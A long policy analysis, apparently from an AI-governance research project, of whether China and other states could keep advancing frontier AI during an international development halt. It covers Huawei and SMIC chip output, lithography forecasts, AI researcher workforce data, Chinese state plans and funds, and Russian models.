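Huawei compensates for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 chips, against 72 in Nvidia's standard rack, and its next design links up to 8,192. *Huawei Connect 2026* (Li, 2026) reports Huawei's claim that the version for the Ascend 960 will train and run models with up to 10 trillion parameters. Such systems use more electricity for the same work, but McGuire lists power generation among the fields in which China equals or surpasses the United States, and a state that cared only about the result could accept the extra electricity use.

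The harder problem is communication between chips. In Nvidia's rack, every chip can exchange data with every other at full speed. Huawei cannot build a network like that for thousands of chips, so distant chips share links that may be congested, and software has to keep the heaviest traffic between neighbours. Huawei has not published the measurements that would show how well this works. Its software is also less mature than Nvidia's. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips with help from Huawei's engineers, but never completed a run and went back to Nvidia.

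Meituan's account of training LongCat 2.0 on Chinese chips suggests that others have since done better. Epoch AI also thinks Huawei's software could plausibly improve as Chinese laboratories that cannot get enough Nvidia chips find faults in it and help to fix them. Cutting off Nvidia chips altogether would push every Chinese laboratory to do this.

### When China could make its own lithography machines

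SMIC can still expand because China already has many of ASML's lithography machines. China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024, according to AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, and can still buy some older immersion models. A coalition could cut off sales, spare parts and repairs, and SMIC would then need Chinese machines.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in June 2026 when Chinese DUV machines for 7-nanometre chips would be in large-scale commercial use. Its first method assumes that China will take as long as the rest of the world did. The global industry took 27 to 30 years to get from early DUV machines to commercial 7-nanometre chips in 2018. Counting from 2002, when China's state-backed toolmaker SMEE was founded, or from 2011, when it sold its first DUV machine, gives 2032 to 2038. The second method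 compares Chinese machines with earlier ones from ASML. The best Chinese immersion machine of 2025 resembled ASML's of 2007, and ASML and its customers needed another 8 to 11 years, which gives 2033 to 2036. The same methods give 2037 to 2044 for EUV machines that can make 5-nanometre chips.

About a month later, news broke that Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company, had begun mass-producing immersion DUV machines. *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) presented this as an embarrassment for the forecast. The news contradicts the forecast less than it seems to, because the forecast concerned machines that factories use in bulk to make 7-nanometre chips. Aishengna planned about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, some critical parts still come from Japan, and the machines trail ASML's in performance and reliability. The first five are on trial in 28-nanometre chip production, according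 to DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026). The bank UBS expects high-volume production of immersion machines within two to five years, according to TrendForce's *China's DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). If UBS is right, the early end of the AI Futures range is more likely than its middle.

EUV is much further off. According to TrendForce, a Chinese prototype produces EUV light, but James (2026) reported in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* that it had made no chips by August 2026. Even once a prototype makes working chips, a commercial machine would still be a long way off. ASML had pre-commercial EUV machines for 13 years before chipmakers used them in mass production. In October 2026, a Shanghai start-up showed a 15-watt light source, whereas ASML's commercial machines use hundreds of watts. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized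 EUV light source debuts at 15W*, estimates that the start-up's light source is three to five years from mass production. UBS thinks China is unlikely to have EUV machines within a decade.

### Self-sufficiency during a halt that lasts decades

During a long halt, a holdout needs enough new chips to replace those that fail and to expand its largest training run. Suppose China starts with 2 million H100e, loses a tenth of its stock each year and improves its algorithms 1.5-fold a year. Suppose also that its largest run grows in proportion to its chip stock, and that superintelligence needs a run a thousand times larger than the largest China could do at the start.

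| China's own output, constant each year | Stock after 20 years | Time to close a thousandfold gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 million H100e | 23 years |
| 1 million H100e | 9 million | 14 years |
| 12 million H100e | 106 million | 8 years |

The second row uses Epoch AI's forecast for 2028 with Chinese HBM alone and assumes no growth after that. So an output of about 1% of Nvidia's would be enough to defeat a twenty-year halt, if the thousandfold gap is right. Reaching the low end of the optimistic case for 2030 would shorten the time needed by about six more years. The forecasts vary widely, but at both ends of the range China could defeat a twenty-year halt but not a five-year one.

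A twenty-year halt would probably give China enough time to reach that output and hold it. If the halt began in 2027, it would end in 2047, after every date in the AI Futures ranges, including those for EUV. Chinese engineers know which of ASML's approaches worked, have recruited some of its former staff, can take apart the machines they own and could use AI systems to speed up their research. One of the main obstacles to Chinese machines is that Chinese chipmakers choose ASML's whenever they can get them, and a cut-off would end that. Restrictions have already pushed chipmakers towards Chinese suppliers for other kinds of equipment. The Chinese memory maker YMTC bought about half its tools from American suppliers before the 2022 restrictions and, according to TrendForce, now aims to build factories mostly from Chinese ones.

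However, SMEE has worked on lithography with state backing since 2002 and still cannot supply chipmakers with 90-nanometre machines at scale for the most demanding steps. ASML relies on 5,100 suppliers, and one missing part can stop a whole machine or factory. For example, Chinese firms make less than 1% of the photoresist, the light-sensitive coating on the wafer, that China uses with DUV machines. If China held out, it would also have to run SMIC's present machines for years without official parts or service. Output could fall well below 1 million H100e in that period. If it collapsed, China would need 23 years instead of 14, as the first row of the table shows.

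The objections are strongest for the first five to ten years, before Chinese machines are ready. Over a halt of several decades, it seems more likely than not that China would become able to make 7-nanometre chips entirely from its own supply chain. EUV would give it better chips, but the table's estimates do not depend on it. A coalition that wanted to hold China back by denying it equipment would need Japanese, Dutch and South Korean suppliers to join from the start, because its best chance is while SMIC still runs on foreign machines.

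## Surveys of researchers: China's AI workforce

China could probably rebuild its chip supply during a long halt, but it would also need people who can use the chips well. The formula for how long a holdout needs represents their work as *a*, the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency. The examples so far use a guess of 1.5-fold a year for a country on its own, and head counts of researchers give that guess some support. In 2025, 41% of the top AI researchers in the main survey worked in China, more than in any other country, and nearly all of those in China had also earned their first degrees there.

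### Counting conference authors

The series began with the Global AI Talent Tracker from MacroPolo, the think tank of the Paulson Institute in Chicago. MacroPolo sampled authors of papers at NeurIPS, an annual AI conference that rejects about three-quarters of submissions. It used the country of an author's first degree as a rough sign of origin, and the country of their employer or university as their place of work. *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) treats these authors as roughly the top fifth of the field. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) reports that 59% of the 675 authors in the 2019 sample worked at American institutions and 11% at Chinese ones. By 2022 the shares were 42% and 28%.

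Damien Ma and Binyi Yang of Carnegie China repeated the exercise in *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (2026), starting with the 25,677 people who wrote the 5,823 papers at NeurIPS 2025. They traced the full careers of more than 10,000 of them, from first degree to current employer, using the profiles researchers fill in on the conference's submission site. By then 41% worked in China and 34% in the United States (Stan, 2026, *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*).

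The traced authors are only about 40% of the total, and those who keep full profiles may differ from those who don't. The size of the American decline also depends on the baseline. Ma and Yang put the American share in 2022 at 46.4%, according to The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*, whereas MacroPolo put it at 42%. The fall is therefore twelve points from Ma and Yang's figure and eight from MacroPolo's, and China leads in 2025 on either baseline.

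A country's AI workforce can grow even as its share of the total falls. NeurIPS accepted 2.2 times as many papers in 2025 as in 2022. If the number of authors grew at the same rate, about 60% more of them worked in the United States in 2025 than in 2022, and more than three times as many worked in China. The growth in China matters more for a halt than the change in rank.

Broader counts put China much further ahead.

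| Count | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2019 authors, by place of work (MacroPolo) | 11% | 59% |
| NeurIPS 2022 authors, by place of work (MacroPolo) | 28% | 42% |
| NeurIPS 2025 authors, by place of work (Carnegie China) | 41% | 34% |
| Active AI researchers (Digital Science, a research-data firm) | 51,000 | 14,000 |
| Bachelor's degrees in science and engineering, 2020 | 1.7 million | 0.5 million |

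The last two rows come from iFeng's *华盛顿邮报：全球AI精英六成来自中国，最强论文也都出自中国* (2026). In both, China has more than three times as many people as the United States, but it has only 1.2 times as many among conference authors. The United States may lead among the top researchers. In 2022, MacroPolo found that far more of the top 2% worked in the United States than in China. The White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025) shows a similar pattern, with China producing more AI-relevant bachelor's degrees and doctorates while the United States has more of the leading laboratories.

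None of these counts singles out the few hundred people who run frontier training. Conference authorship probably misses more of them in the United States, where several leading companies keep their best methods secret. Google was the top workplace in the 2022 ranking but had fallen behind Peking University, Tsinghua University and South Korea's KAIST by 2025, possibly because it publishes less than it did.

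### The authors of DeepSeek's papers

The best evidence on the people who build Chinese frontier models is a study of DeepSeek by Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart of the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University. In April 2025 they traced the careers of the 223 researchers behind the company's first five main papers. Their June 2026 update covers seven papers and 356 authors. They could establish affiliations for 271 of these authors, of whom 145 (53.5%) had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions. The share of all 356 authors would be 41% if the other 85 all had foreign experience and 65% if none did.

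Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech* describes the DeepSeek team as "entirely educated in China", but Johnston and Zegart's data contradict this. Eighty authors had held an American affiliation, and they were the most cited group, averaging 4,108 citations each. Only ten of the 31 people who appear on all seven papers have purely Chinese careers, so the laboratory's core has much more foreign experience than the staff around it.

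Foreign training hardly matters for a halt that began soon, because most of those 80 people are already in China. It would matter more in a halt of several decades, because the present core would retire and its successors would have trained entirely in China. DeepSeek shows that researchers without foreign experience can do most of the work at a frontier laboratory, but not that they could lead one.

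DeepSeek is also only one company. Its author lists don't distinguish the people who designed a training run from those who cleaned its data, so 356 is an upper limit on its number of frontier researchers. The number who are hard to replace may be closer to 31.

### Who stays, who returns and who cannot leave

Most Chinese AI researchers in the United States appear to stay there, though there have been some prominent returns. Yang Zhilin, for example, went home after his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and founded Moonshot in 2023. Sheehan and Zhuang tracked the 100 researchers in MacroPolo's 2019 sample who had first degrees from China and worked at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. CSET's *A U.S. Secret Weapon in A.I.* found that nine out of ten Chinese nationals who finished American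 AI doctorates through 2018 stayed in the country for at least five years.

Sheehan and Zhuang measured the rate of return the right way, by starting with people in the United States and tracking where they went. Johnston and Zegart seem to contradict their result, since 70.3% of the internationally mobile DeepSeek authors ended up in China, but they started with a Chinese company's papers and traced careers backward, so they were bound to find many people who had returned.

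The larger change is that fewer people leave China in the first place. iFeng reports that 69% of NeurIPS authors with first degrees from Chinese universities worked in China in 2025, up from 57% in 2022. Some of the rise may be temporary. The China Research Collective's *China AI Atlas*, a small data project, warns that recent cohorts are very large and that many young researchers have not yet had to decide where to settle.

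American policy pushes in the same direction. The Trump administration has proposed a fee of $103,265 on new H-1B visas, the usual permit for skilled workers, according to Stan. Huxiu's *全世界的年轻人，想去哪里做研究？* (2026) describes a further charge of $100,000 on foreign graduates who want to stay and work after an American degree, and reports that international applications for doctorates fell 21%. In the Washington Post, Ma asked the US government to lift an order from Trump's first term that restricts Chinese graduate students.

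Beijing has made it harder for AI workers to leave China. Soon after DeepSeek released its R1 model in early 2025, some of its staff began handing over their passports, according to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*. In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that people doing important AI work at private companies, including Alibaba, needed official approval to travel abroad. Reuters repeated the report in *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek* (2026) but could not verify it. In September Bloomberg reported that some executives' spouses and children now needed permission too, even for short trips, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA.

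The published rules are narrower. Since 15 September, officials have been able to stop citizens from leaving China if they endanger industrial or technological security by breaking technology export rules (ABC News, *China can block citizens from leaving over national security*, 2026). China's internet regulator says this will not affect ordinary travellers.

Chinese researchers stayed in the United States while its laboratories had the best chips and the most interesting work, and a halt would end much of that work. Chinese graduates made up 38% of the top researchers at American organisations in 2022, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*, and Carnegie China found that the share had risen four points by 2025. That is roughly 1,500 people in the 2025 sample, compared with about 4,200 who worked in China. If a quarter of those 1,500 went home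 to continue their work, China's elite workforce would grow by about 9%. The drafts' ban on helping outsiders could hardly bind Chinese citizens who move back to China.

### Research without foreign colleagues

China's AI workforce depends very little on recruits from abroad. In the 2025 sample, 57% had first degrees from China and 69% of those worked there, which is 39% of the whole sample. In total, 41% of the sample worked in China, so at least 19 in 20 of the elite researchers there had also taken their first degrees there. Beijing has tried to attract foreigners with grants and a new visa, with little success. For every 30 Chinese AI researchers in the United States in 2025, only one person had made the opposite move, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026). China would therefore lose few researchers if a halt closed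 its borders, since it has few foreign staff. The United States is far more exposed. Only 13% of the sample had American first degrees, so more than three-fifths of those who worked there had taken their first degrees elsewhere.

As a crude estimate, if the worldwide field's threefold yearly gain in efficiency were proportional to its number of top researchers, China's 41% would by itself give a = 0.41 × ln(3) = 0.45 in the formula, or about 1.6-fold a year. With constant hardware, China would then need 15 years to close a thousandfold gap, instead of the 17 in the earlier table.

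It is probably too pessimistic to assume that the progress of a country working alone would be proportional to its number of researchers, because large fields duplicate a lot of work. If progress grew only with the square root of the number of researchers, China would keep 64% of the old pace, or about twofold a year, and would need ten years. But many Chinese researchers at NeurIPS work on topics far from frontier training, and those who do work on it would have fewer chips for experiments than the Americans who contributed to the old pace.

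Losing new foreign papers would hurt Chinese researchers most at first, and how much would depend on how original their own work is. Kyle Chan told a US House committee in April 2026 that distillation cannot fully explain the progress of Chinese laboratories, which have published innovations that American researchers recognise. One of the three best papers at NeurIPS 2025 came from a team led by Alibaba's Qwen group, according to AI World, which analysed every accepted paper.

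Papers leave out much practical knowledge, such as which faults in a training run to worry about and which to ignore. In *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026), Li, a researcher at the Singapore institute RSIS, fears that present barriers already block the exchange of this knowledge: "What stops moving is the tacit layer." The loss would slow China, but nobody has measured by how much. The effect would shrink over time, because Chinese laboratories now do large training runs themselves and can learn from their own failures.

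### The same counts for other states

| | First degree there | Works there | Share of own talent it keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 57% (2025) | 41% (2025) | 69% (2025) |
| United States | 13% (2025) | 34% (2025) | 89% (2025) |
| Europe | 17% (2019) | 10% (2019) | 60% (2025) |
| India | At least 6% (2019) | Close to none (2019) | About 20% (2022) |

The Indian figure in the first column is a minimum, calculated from the 11% of researchers at American institutions in 2019 who had first degrees from India. India produces more AI-relevant bachelor's degrees than the United States, but most of its best researchers leave. Europe loses two-fifths of its best researchers, and ETH Zurich and Oxford are no longer among the top-ranked institutions. South Korea is rising and ranks fourth, according to Herald Economy's *최상위 AI 인재들, 미국보다 중국 많이 선택…한국 4위* (2026).

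Countries other than China and the United States account for only a quarter of the 2025 sample. If algorithmic progress is proportional to the number of researchers, a state with 5% of them would improve its algorithms by less than 6% a year. With constant hardware, it would need more than a century to close a thousandfold gap. By this measure, only China and the United States have enough people to continue frontier research for long without outside help. The calculation assumes that a state works alone, and a smaller state could progress faster by copying published methods and hiring emigrants.

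### When AI does the research

All of this assumes that people do the research. AI systems already write much of the code, including the low-level kind at which Kimi K3 did well. If AI can do a share f of the work almost instantly and people have to do the rest, research goes 1/(1 − f) times as fast. China's 15 years in the proportional case would fall to about 7.7 years if AI did half the work, which doubles the speed, and to about 1.5 years if it did 90%, which makes research ten times as fast.

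Experiments limit how much AI can speed up research, because AI cannot speed up a training run that is waiting for chips. If such runs take up a third of research time, research can go at most three times as fast, and China would still need about five years. A holdout short of chips would also have to divide them between experiments and the AI systems that propose the experiments.

Until AI can do all the research, a country with more researchers keeps its advantage, because AI multiplies each researcher's output. During a halt, the size of that speed-up would depend on the best models the holdout already has or can train itself, and China starts with strong ones. If AI could eventually do all the research, the number of researchers would stop mattering and the pace would depend on chips. Denying a holdout visiting scientists, or encouraging its own researchers to emigrate, would then achieve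 almost nothing, and a state with many chips and few researchers could become a technical pivot.

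## Official plans and budgets: what the Chinese state is building

China's published plans and funds put far more money into chipmaking, data centres and the everyday use of AI than into making models more capable. None of the main plans or funds pays for a national project to build superintelligence. They show what China would already have in place if it stayed out of a halt, including ways to direct private companies whose founders say they want to build AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

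### Plans from 2017 to 2030

In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the New Generation AI Development Plan (available in English as DigiChina's *China's 'New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan'*, 2017). The plan aimed to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, achieve major theoretical breakthroughs by 2025 and make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. According to MacroPolo, the core AI industry's output was to grow from 150 billion yuan in 2020 to 400 billion in 2025 and more than 1 trillion (about $140 billion) in 2030. China could reach the 2030 output target by selling robots and factory software, without building any frontier models.

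The AI Plus initiative of August 2025 is mostly about adopting AI. The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025) sets a target of more than 70% penetration for smart devices and AI agents by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. It covers six fields, from science and industry to public administration. It also promises support for AI chips and very large computing clusters, but none of its dated targets concerns model capability. A follow-up plan for manufacturing, which CSET translated, aims to use three to five general-purpose models in factories.

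The national legislature approved the 15th Five-Year Plan, which runs to 2030, in March 2026. The plan mentions AI 52 times, against six in the previous plan, according to Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, a Washington economics think tank, in DigiChina's collection of analysts' comments, *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026). According to the translation in EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, the government will take "unconventional measures" to achieve breakthroughs in integrated circuits and several other technologies. It will also develop AI chips, look for more efficient ways to train models and carry out feasibility studies for very large AI clusters, though the plan does not yet commit it to building them.

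Nobody outside the government knows what the unconventional measures will be. Kendra Schaefer, in Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance*, points to an article in the journal of the Central Party School, which trains senior officials. The article gives American and European chip laws, with their large subsidies and local-production rules, as examples of such measures. But Schaefer found no large new subsidy programme in the documents published with the plan.

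### Money announced and money spent

| Fund | Announced size | Where the money comes from | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Fund III (May 2024) | 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion) | Finance ministry, state banks, local governments' investment firms | Chipmaking |
| National AI Industry Investment Fund (2025) | 60 billion yuan over 13 years | Big Fund III | Computing power, algorithms, data and applications |
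| National Venture Capital Guidance Fund (December 2025) | 1 trillion yuan | 100 billion from the central government, the rest from others | Young companies in chips, AI, quantum technology, biomedicine and other fields |

The Chinese state has far less to spend on AI than the 1.4 trillion yuan its three funds add up to. Zhang (2025) reports that all the money in the AI fund comes from Big Fund III, the third round of the state's main chip fund, so that total counts 60 billion yuan twice. Much of the money in Big Fund III has also only been promised. The Standard reports that the six largest state banks proposed to contribute 114 billion yuan, a third of the fund, but that figure doesn't show how much money has reached factories.

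The largest figure, a 1 trillion yuan target for the national venture capital guidance fund, is also the least certain. Xinhua's *China unveils national venture capital guidance fund to boost innovation* (2025) reports that the fund will run for twenty years and invest through three regional funds and more than 600 smaller ones. The central government provided 100 billion yuan and hopes others will contribute the rest, according to Caixin's *China Launches $14 Billion State Fund to Back Strategic Tech Industries* (2025). The three regional funds registered contributions of 29.6, 47.1 and 45.05 billion yuan, about 122 billion in total, according to GMT8 Press' *The establishment of three sub-funds of the National Venture Capital Guidance Fund* (2025). If that total includes all the central money, other contributors had promised only about 22 billion yuan by the launch. At least 70% of the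 fund must go to seed-stage and early-stage companies, few of which could afford a frontier training run.

The AI fund has about 4.6 billion yuan (less than $700 million) a year over its 13-year life. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, invested more than four times that much of his own money when the company first raised outside funding in June 2026. Fortune (2026) had reported in May that the Big Fund would lead the round, but Jiang and Chen later explained in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding secures Liang Wenfeng’s grip* that it did not. Liang supplied 20 billion of the roughly 50 billion yuan. TMTPost's *DeepSeek Completes Record $7.4 Billion First External Funding Round* (2026) puts Tencent's share at 10 billion and the national AI fund's at 1 billion, about 2%.

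State money matters more across the wider industry. State-affiliated investors supplied over 90% of the capital committed in China's private-equity market in 2025, up from just under 79% in 2021, according to *How Beijing became China's biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* (Chen, 2026). The share rose partly because foreign and private investors pulled back, which would have raised it even if the state had spent no more. But the state has also become more active. Government-linked investors took part in more than 140 Chinese AI deals in 2025, against fewer than ten a year before 2018, according to PitchBook data cited by Fortune.

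Some of the earlier chip money went to waste, amid failures and corruption scandals (Fortune, 2024). The best-known failure is Wuhan Hongxin, a chipmaker that announced a project worth about 128 billion yuan and ran out of money in 2020 without selling a chip. In 2022 the party's anti-corruption investigators opened cases against Ding Wenwu, who ran the Big Fund, and Lu Jun, the former head of the company that managed its investments. The Big Fund also backed SMIC, which now makes most of Huawei's AI chips, so the programme has not been a failure despite the waste.

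### Eastern Data, Western Compute

Since 2022 the Eastern Data, Western Compute programme has steered data centres to China's western regions, where land and electricity are cheap. The Next Web reports that Inner Mongolia has signed about $27 billion of AI computing projects as part of this effort, though that figure doesn't show how much has been built. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) counts more than 30 cities developing AI computing centres, though many western sites still do mostly ordinary computing and storage.

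Schaefer explains in DigiChina that so much capacity stands idle because local governments, racing to meet targets for going digital, built data centres without checking whether the local grid could supply them or whether anyone wanted to use them. Many state companies and agencies also run their own machines instead of renting, so many small installations compete for the same scarce AI chips. A state-backed think tank puts China's rate of cloud use at about 28%, against roughly 60% in the United States. The new plan gives central planners more say over where data centres go and continues work on a national network that sends computing jobs to underused ones.

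A holdout would gain less from this network than it seems. Sending jobs to distant sites works well for answering users' questions, which could free chips elsewhere, but it does little for a single large training run. The idle buildings and grid connections would help only once China had chips to use there.

### State laboratories in Beijing, Shanghai and Wuhan

The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) is the state laboratory that most explicitly aims to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking. The city government and the science ministry backed it from its founding in 2020. Its leader is Zhu Songchun, formerly of the University of California, Los Angeles. CSET considers the project credible because of his network and his openness to different methods, and notes that BIGAI has chosen not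 to build very large language models.

In Wuhan, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation and Huawei are working with a city development zone on AI agents that learn by acting in natural environments, with plans to extend the project nationwide. CSET thinks this could matter far more than DeepSeek's early work did. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, which opened in 2020, takes a more mainstream approach and publishes open-weight language models called InternLM.

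Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai and ByteDance built the leading Chinese models of 2026, and none came from a state laboratory. BIGAI and the Wuhan project matter because they could find an approach that needs so little compute that denying China chips would not stop it. There is no sign yet that either has found one.

### The dispute over a state AGI project

In *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* (2025), Matthew Johnson argues that a state project exists and that AGI is a top priority within the party's increasingly centralised technology planning. His main evidence is BIGAI and a 2018 Politburo session where, he says, Xi Jinping put the 2017 plan into operation.

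The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) argues the opposite, that China is pursuing long-term development while American companies pursue superintelligence. The Five-Year Plan gives this view some support. GMF's *China’s Next Technology Push* finds that the plan favours broad deployment over an exclusive focus on the frontier, and Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) calls the plan's tone on AI "remarkably subdued". In *China’s next five-year bet on AI*, Rebecca Arcesati of the Berlin think tank MERICS expects planners to bet heavily on robots and brain-computer interfaces.

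Analysts disagree about the government's promise in the plan to explore "pathways towards general AI". Schaefer reads this as the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national plan, though a hedged one. The writer Johanna Costigan points out in DigiChina that the Chinese term, 通用人工智能, literally means "general-purpose" AI, which need not resemble a human mind. The term goes back to the 2017 plan, and the annual government work report, which sets the priorities for 2026, leaves it out. Costigan concludes that Beijing considers AGI worth researching but not worth staking the country's future on. In the plan's section on brain science, however, the government promises to build a "brain-inspired general intelligence system", which resembles BIGAI's programme more than anything DeepSeek does.

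Private companies are less guarded about their aims. Liang told investors that DeepSeek had no interest in anything that did not make its models more intelligent, according to a source in Jiang and Chen. A transcript that circulated in July purportedly shows him setting out a route to AGI, but Bloomberg could not authenticate it (Fan and Li, 2026, *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*). Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, said in September 2025 that his company's ultimate goal was artificial superintelligence. Chinese laboratories tend to define AGI as AI "smart enough to do human work", according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026). That is well short of superintelligence, but human work includes AI research, and MIRI fears that an AI able to do that research would start a feedback loop.

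The sceptics have the stronger argument about the state. Johnson shows that the party is interested in AGI and funds laboratories pursuing it. But a crash project would also need a very large training cluster and a matching budget, and the published funds appear to be meant for chips and start-ups. Public documents can't rule out a secret programme, but one that trained frontier models would need a site about as large as Horinger, and satellite images would probably reveal it eventually.

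The dispute matters less for a halt than it might seem, because a halt would fail whether a private Chinese company or a state laboratory built superintelligence.

### How Beijing steers private laboratories

Since 2023, companies have had to register generative AI services with the internet regulator before offering them to the public in China, and many services must first pass a security assessment. The rule does not cover models that a company only trains or uses internally. It could keep a dangerous model off the Chinese market, but it gives officials no routine way to check training.

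Data centres that receive government support must use only Chinese chips, and must replace the foreign ones in unfinished projects, according to Tao. Some provinces also cut electricity bills by up to half for large centres that use domestic chips. Companies act before anyone orders them to, Charles Sun of Yale writes in DigiChina. Z.ai, for example, adapted its models to Huawei and Cambricon chips because public-sector customers expect it. Beijing interferes much less with how companies train their models. USCC (2026), from a commission that advises the US Congress, notes that Chinese leaders have not put the same pressure on training methods such as distillation.

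**Capital.** In April 2026 China's economic planning agency told Moonshot, StepFun and ByteDance to refuse American investment unless the government cleared it, according to Fortune. China Daily reported that state funds and the state-owned operator China Mobile have become shareholders in Moonshot. At DeepSeek, the national AI fund is reportedly the only outside investor with voting rights and the only one free to sell within five years. Reuters repeated this from The Information in *China's AI startup DeepSeek closes over $7b funding with unusual deal structure* (2026) but could not verify it. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, still controls the company.

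Communist Party rules say that any company with at least three party members must have a party cell, and company law requires firms to accommodate it. Outsiders can rarely tell how much a cell influences what engineers train. The travel approvals that AI staff now need are probably a stronger form of control, because they apply to the people a laboratory would find hardest to replace.

### Could Beijing start a crash programme, or stop its own firms?

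Beijing could probably start a crash programme quickly, because it has influence over the companies, the banks and the electricity grid. If it gathered a quarter of the roughly 2 million H100e in China at one site, that site would be about four times the size of the VNET site at Ulanqab. In the formula for how long a holdout needs, a fourfold increase in C saves about nine months if effective compute is growing sixfold a year, and almost three and a half years if growth is only 1.5-fold. A crash programme would therefore help China most after a coalition had cut off its chips, which is also when Beijing would have the strongest reason to start one.

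The practical obstacles are considerable. The chips come from several makers and do not work well together. Half a million H100e in one place would need about a gigawatt of power, more than any known Chinese AI site has today. Schaefer doubts that the state can do much more to speed up chip development, since the remaining problems are in engineering. The Five-Year Plan also loosens state direction of research. Ben Murphy of CSET notes in DigiChina that it gives leading companies more freedom to choose their technical routes, because discoveries in state universities too often fail to reach industry.

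Stopping its own firms would be easier for China in some ways. Only a handful of Chinese companies can train frontier models, and officials know where most of their chips and people are. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, writes in DigiChina that Chinese regulators tend to leave new technology alone until the risks become obvious, then intervene quickly. In November 2020, regulators halted the financial company Ant Group's share listing two days before trading was due to begin.

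A ban on advanced training would cost the state far more than that did. State funds own part of the industry, and provinces have signed billions of dollars of contracts on the expectation that it will grow, so local officials would have strong reasons to ignore violations. Beijing could still impose a ban without joining a treaty if its leaders came to fear losing control of the technology. But foreign inspectors could not check compliance, so the ban might do little to persuade a worried US government that China had stopped.

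## Russia, India, Iran and North Korea on the same measures

Russia, India, Iran and North Korea could also refuse to join a halt. None of them could build superintelligence alone within twenty years unless it takes little more computing power than today's models. Russia comes closest, but it gets its most useful methods and many of its models from China, which is also its best hope for new chips. How dangerous the four could become therefore depends largely on whether China refuses too.

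Epoch AI's customs data put 72% of recent AI compute in the United States and about 10% in China, which leaves roughly 18% for all other countries combined. Training is even more concentrated. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* adds up the estimated compute used to train notable models and finds that the United States and China now account for nearly all of it.

| | Best domestic model | AI compute | Chip production | State programme |
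|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | GigaChat 3.5 Ultra, about seven months behind China | Probably tens of thousands of H100e, with little new supply | Microcontrollers and simple processors | Target of one exaflop by 2030 |
| India | Sarvam 105B | About 58,000 subsidised chips; American firms plan far more | First large plant under construction, for older chip generations | IndiaAI Mission, about $1.2 billion |
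| Iran | None near the frontier | Unknown, probably small | None for AI | Plans with little visible output |
| North Korea | None known | Unknown, probably very small | None for AI | Hacking units that raise money for the state |

### Russia

Sber, the state-controlled bank, and Yandex, which runs the main search engine, build Russia's leading models. Sber released its flagship with open weights in July 2026 (Mitchell, 2026, *Sber launches GigaChat 3.5 Ultra as open source AI*). The model card, *GigaChat 3.5 Ultra*, gives an average of 60.1 on fifteen tests, against 61.0 for DeepSeek V3.2, which came out in December 2025. That puts Sber about seven months behind China. In September, Sber's chief executive, German Gref, estimated the gap at half a year. He blamed a shortage of computing power, which limits how many experiments his engineers can run in parallel (Computerra, 2026, *Российским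 ИИ-моделям не хватает вычислительных мощностей для конкуренции с Китаем*).

The true lag is probably longer. Several of the fifteen tests measure skill in Russian. On Terminal-Bench 2, a set of long computing tasks, GigaChat scored 13.5% and DeepSeek scored 29.2%. By July, DeepSeek had also replaced V3.2 with the much stronger V4 Pro.

Yandex built its October 2025 Alice AI model by further training Alibaba's Qwen3, with an emphasis on Russian. A year later it published *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), which it trained from scratch on 17.5 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The model has 80 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token, so the main run took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. MIRI's draft treaty would allow a run of that size under supervision. Sber very probably exceeded the draft's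 ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP with GigaChat 3.5 Ultra, which uses 28 billion parameters per token and would pass that ceiling after about 6 trillion tokens of training.

Both models still draw heavily on Chinese research. Yandex's uses an attention method that Moonshot published, and Sber's uses one from DeepSeek. Many other Russian developers don't train their own models. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* finds that Russia mostly adapts open-weight models such as Llama, Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek for government and military use. Meduza's *Demand for Chinese AI models surged in Russia* (2026) reports that even on Yandex's cloud platform, Qwen and DeepSeek handled more than a third of the tokens in the first half of 2026.

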